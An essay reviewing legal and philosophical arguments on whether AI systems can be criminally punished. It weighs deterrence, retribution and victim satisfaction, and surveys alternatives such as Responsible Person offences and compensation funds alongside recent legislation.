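In a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, Peter Asaro, a professor of media studies, argues that deterrence makes sense only for moral agents who can recognise that their own choices resemble those of others who have been punished. An accountant who reads about a colleague's conviction for fraud may think twice about her own books. The diagnosis system makes no such comparison, so on his view it can't be deterred. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend likewise object that machines can't grasp punishment. In Giannini's account, Hu replies that the three consider only existing robots.

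Hu's reply is fair but incomplete. Abbott and Sarch agree that an AI system that responds to punishment is possible in theory, but they doubt that this would be the best design. A programmer who could make a system change its behaviour after a conviction might do better to make it obey the law from the start. That is easier with a simple rule than with a vague standard. It's fairly easy to program a car to stop at red lights, but much harder to program it to make exceptions for unspecified emergencies. A system might therefore learn something from verdicts about what "reasonable care" requires, but that would not be deterrence.

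Their main answer to Asaro is that punishing an AI system could deter people. Developers, owners and users would lose a system's earnings if a court destroyed it, which gives them a reason not to create systems that do serious harm. H.L.A. Hart made a similar argument about punishing humans. Jeremy Bentham thought it pointless to punish children or the insane, because the threat could not have influenced them, and Hart answered that punishing them might still make other people more likely to obey the law. There are other reasons to spare a child, such as lower culpability, but an AI system with no interests can't be wronged by punishment, so punishing it to influence others is easier to defend.

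It is less clear which people the punishment would deter. Abbott and Sarch's case concerns crimes with no identifiable human culprit, which they call Hard AI Crime. They begin with a real program, the Random Darknet Shopper, which received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace and had its purchases sent to a Swiss art gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized the program in 2015 and later returned it with everything except the Ecstasy.

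That case is fairly easy, because people had chosen to send the program to a market that sold illegal goods. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program for buying college dormitory supplies that learns from its users to shop more widely and buys Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. The fear of losing the program might make careless developers test it more. Careful developers have already taken every reasonable precaution, so the fear could only make them take unreasonable ones or keep the program off the market. That might be a good result for some very dangerous systems, but it would be a bad one for a diagnosis system that saves more patients than it kills.

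The threat of deletion is also poorly matched to the harm a system does and to how careless its owner was. Suppose two hospitals each lose a patient to a diagnosis system's mistake. One hospital paid $3 million for its system, and the other downloaded a free one. Deleting both systems would cost the first hospital $3 million, while the second would lose an afternoon's work, even if it had been far more careless. A fine could reflect both the harm and each hospital's carelessness.

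### Who bears the loss?

If the court puts the diagnosis system out of use for a year, the hospital has to pay for a replacement and the patients may wait longer for a diagnosis. Abbott and Sarch call this problem "spillover" and point out that it isn't unique to AI. Fines on companies reduce the wealth of innocent shareholders, and a prison sentence can harm the prisoner's children. They conclude that spillover is a reason to design punishments carefully and not a complete bar to punishing AI.

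The comparison leaves out that prisoners suffer from their punishment along with their children. If the diagnosis system has no interests, the whole burden of its punishment falls on others.

American law has a similar practice in civil asset forfeiture, which lets the state take property used in a crime even when its owner is innocent. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, accepts that forfeiture does tremendous harm to owners, with little evidence of a benefit to outweigh it. She thinks autonomous robots differ from property such as cars because they cause harm themselves, much as a dog does, while a car is only a tool. The law sometimes allows officials to destroy a dangerous dog over its owner's objections, so it might reasonably take away a dangerous robot as well.

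This explains why the law might target the robot, but the owner loses just as much either way. The comparison with dogs also weakens the case for a criminal trial. The Californian statute that Mulligan cites allows an animal control department to destroy a vicious dog without convicting it, if releasing it would seriously threaten the public.

Mulligan suggests ways to spare the owner when a robot is unique or unusually expensive. Someone could examine the code for a way to prevent the harm, or erase some of the robot's memory and make it learn again. Another possibility comes from medieval English law. An object that had killed someone, known as a deodand, was forfeit to the Crown, but in practice owners usually kept the object and paid its value. Abbott and Sarch suggest a fund to cover an AI system's criminal liability, which people would have to set up before operating the system.

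Protecting owners in these ways makes it harder to deter them. A hospital that recovers its losses from a fund has little reason to fear the sentence, unless careless hospitals have to pay more into the fund. If nobody compensates the hospital, the sentence may deter it, but a hospital that took every precaution would lose as much as one that took none. The court could compensate only careful hospitals, but it would then have to decide how careful each hospital had been, just as it would if it tried the hospital for negligence without trying the software.

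### Can software deserve punishment?

Retributivists think that giving culpable people what they deserve is valuable even when it prevents no crime. Abbott and Sarch give the example of a murderer who is now too infirm to reoffend and whose punishment would remain secret. The punishment would deter nobody, but there might still be a reason to impose it. Extending this reasoning to the diagnosis system would require showing that the system was culpable and that its punishment was bad for it.

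Abbott and Sarch suggest that the law could treat an AI system as culpable by attributing a human's state of mind to it. Courts already attribute an employee's state of mind to a company, and they could treat an AI system as reckless when its developers were reckless. But then the developers could be punished, and they would be the ones who deserved it. In a Hard AI Crime, no human has a culpable state of mind that courts could attribute to the system, as Abbott and Sarch partly acknowledge.

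Abbott and Sarch also consider whether deletion could be bad for a system that feels nothing. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can go well or badly for a plant, because living things have characteristic functions such as growth and reproduction. An AI system has functions too, so one could say that deletion sets back its interests in a thin sense. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, replied that having interests requires at least a rudimentary capacity for thought, which plants lack. Abbott and Sarch don't choose between these views. Feinberg's seems better here, because a thermostat also has a function, and nobody would say that breaking one could give it what it deserved.

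Philosophers disagree about what free will is, but Mulligan thinks that if it means only acting as one intended without outside force, the idea applies almost equally to autonomous robots. She argues that a robot is either as blameworthy as a human or like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve any treatment. Either way, its moral status gives no one a reason to spare it. That seems right, but if the robot is like a rock, its moral status gives no one a reason to punish it either. Mulligan therefore needs a reason for punishment that has nothing to do with the robot, and she finds one in the feelings of its victims.

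### Satisfying the victim

Compensation alone can leave people unsatisfied. Mulligan imagines a society in which a generous charity quickly pays everyone hit by a car, while the driver faces no consequences. The injured pedestrian might still feel that something was missing. Mulligan calls this satisfaction, meaning the restoration of the social standing and balance of power between the victim and the wrongdoer. When an autonomous robot does the harm, she thinks victims may need to direct their anger at the robot itself.

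Mulligan's example is a gardening robot that learns from unusual experiences to break ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of that model does this, and the programmers can't explain it. Mulligan argues that the robot is then the best answer to what caused the damage, and that being angry with it is as rational as being upset with a dog for biting the mailman.

The psychology Mulligan cites only partly supports her proposal. One paper found that revenge can prolong people's distress because they keep thinking about the person they punished. Another found that revenge satisfies people when the offender both suffers and recognises that the suffering results from the earlier wrong. An AI system may be unable to recognise this in a way that humans appreciate, so Mulligan wants an authority or the public to recognise the wrong formally. But formal recognition doesn't require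 punishing the robot. The patient's family could hear at a public inquest that the diagnosis was wrong and that the death was avoidable.

Mulligan thinks victims would get the most satisfaction from *noxal surrender*, an early medieval practice of giving the victim's family the animal or object that had caused a death. A family given the gardening robot could do what it liked with it, including hitting it with a baseball bat. A family given the diagnosis system would receive a copy of the software, which would mean little unless the hospital deleted its own copies.

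Hu makes a broader case for convicting robots. In Giannini's summary, Hu argues that punishment expresses the community's disapproval of wrongful conduct, and that this matters more when no human is at fault. Hu also expects robot liability to give victims emotional relief and to help investigators find guilty humans, since people who were not at fault would have a reason to cooperate. Hu does not think punishing the humans instead would be enough, because the law would punish them only for failing to prevent the harm, and nobody would answer for the harmful act itself.

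A court could express disapproval by convicting the diagnosis system. But if the hospital and the programmers were careful, and the software is incapable of disregarding a patient's life, nobody and nothing deserves that disapproval. The death would be a terrible accident, and the court would be falsely telling the family that someone had wronged them.

Abbott and Sarch argue that criminal law could lose some of its legitimacy if people widely see robots as blameworthy and the law refuses to condemn them, even if the public is mistaken. They also warn that punishing AI systems to placate people who want retaliation would resemble giving in to mob justice.

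In the studies by Lima, Cha and colleagues, the people who wanted to punish automated agents did not attribute mental states to them or believe that the punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution. They agreed with Hallevy's later view on both purposes. This gives some support to the worry about legitimacy, since their wish to punish doesn't depend on a belief that punishment works. But the researchers surveyed the general public, not people injured by a machine, so the results can't show whether punishing the machine would give victims the satisfaction that Mulligan hopes for.

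### Changing the law on people instead

Abbott and Sarch would rather change the law on people, largely because of the problems that punishing AI would create. To convict an AI system, the law would probably have to make it a legal person. That status could carry obligations and no rights, but they worry about "rights creep", in which AI systems gradually acquire rights as American corporations have done. Treating software as an offender might also lead people to see it as more human than it is and to trust it too much. Joanna Bryson and colleagues warn that companies could use a machine's legal status to shift blame away from themselves. In principle, Hallevy's theory doesn't allow this, because the system's guilt never reduces anyone else's. In practice, a prosecutor with a limited budget might convict the system and not pursue anyone else.

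Abbott and Sarch would create new offences for people who fail to design, test, train or monitor an AI system responsibly. Each system would also have a Responsible Person, who could be an individual or a company. For a commercial product this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify a developer. The Responsible Person would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly breaching the role's duties of supervision. Abbott and Sarch are much more reluctant to convict a Responsible Person who did nothing wrong. They suggest a fund for victims whom nobody else would compensate, like the American scheme for vaccine injuries, which pays without proof of fault and is funded by a tax on vaccines.

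The supplier would be the Responsible Person for the diagnosis system. If it had ignored reports of missed diagnoses from other hospitals, a court could convict it for that. If it had monitored the system properly and the death was still unforeseeable, nobody would be guilty and the fund would pay the family. The proposal still leaves some cases in which a machine kills and no one is convicted. But it ensures that somebody has a clear duty to watch for the danger, and a supplier can respond to a threat in the way Asaro requires.

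Legislators have mostly followed the same course. In a 2017 report, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots as one way to address problems of civil liability. Abbott and Sarch report that more than 150 experts objected in an open letter. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and the European Union revised its rules on defective products instead. The new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 2026, expressly covers software. It also helps victims who can show that a defect is likely but can't prove it because the technology is too complex. Abbott and Sarch had identified both of these gaps in product liability. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI places its obligations on states and makes no provision for trying AI systems.

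Criminal legislation has also concentrated on people and companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way a car drives itself, and makes it an offence for the company behind the car to withhold or falsify important safety information. *Robot Facilitated Crime* discusses heavier penalties for people who use AI to commit crimes, which bills in Italy had proposed. Italy adopted a law of this kind in September 2025. A longer sentence for a fraudster who uses AI can at least work as a threat, because the fraudster can find out about it beforehand.

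The US states of Idaho and Utah went further and ruled out legal personhood for AI, in 2022 and 2024 respectively. Either statute would be a serious obstacle to prosecuting the diagnosis system, but would not prevent a regulator from withdrawing the system or a court from convicting the company that supplied it.
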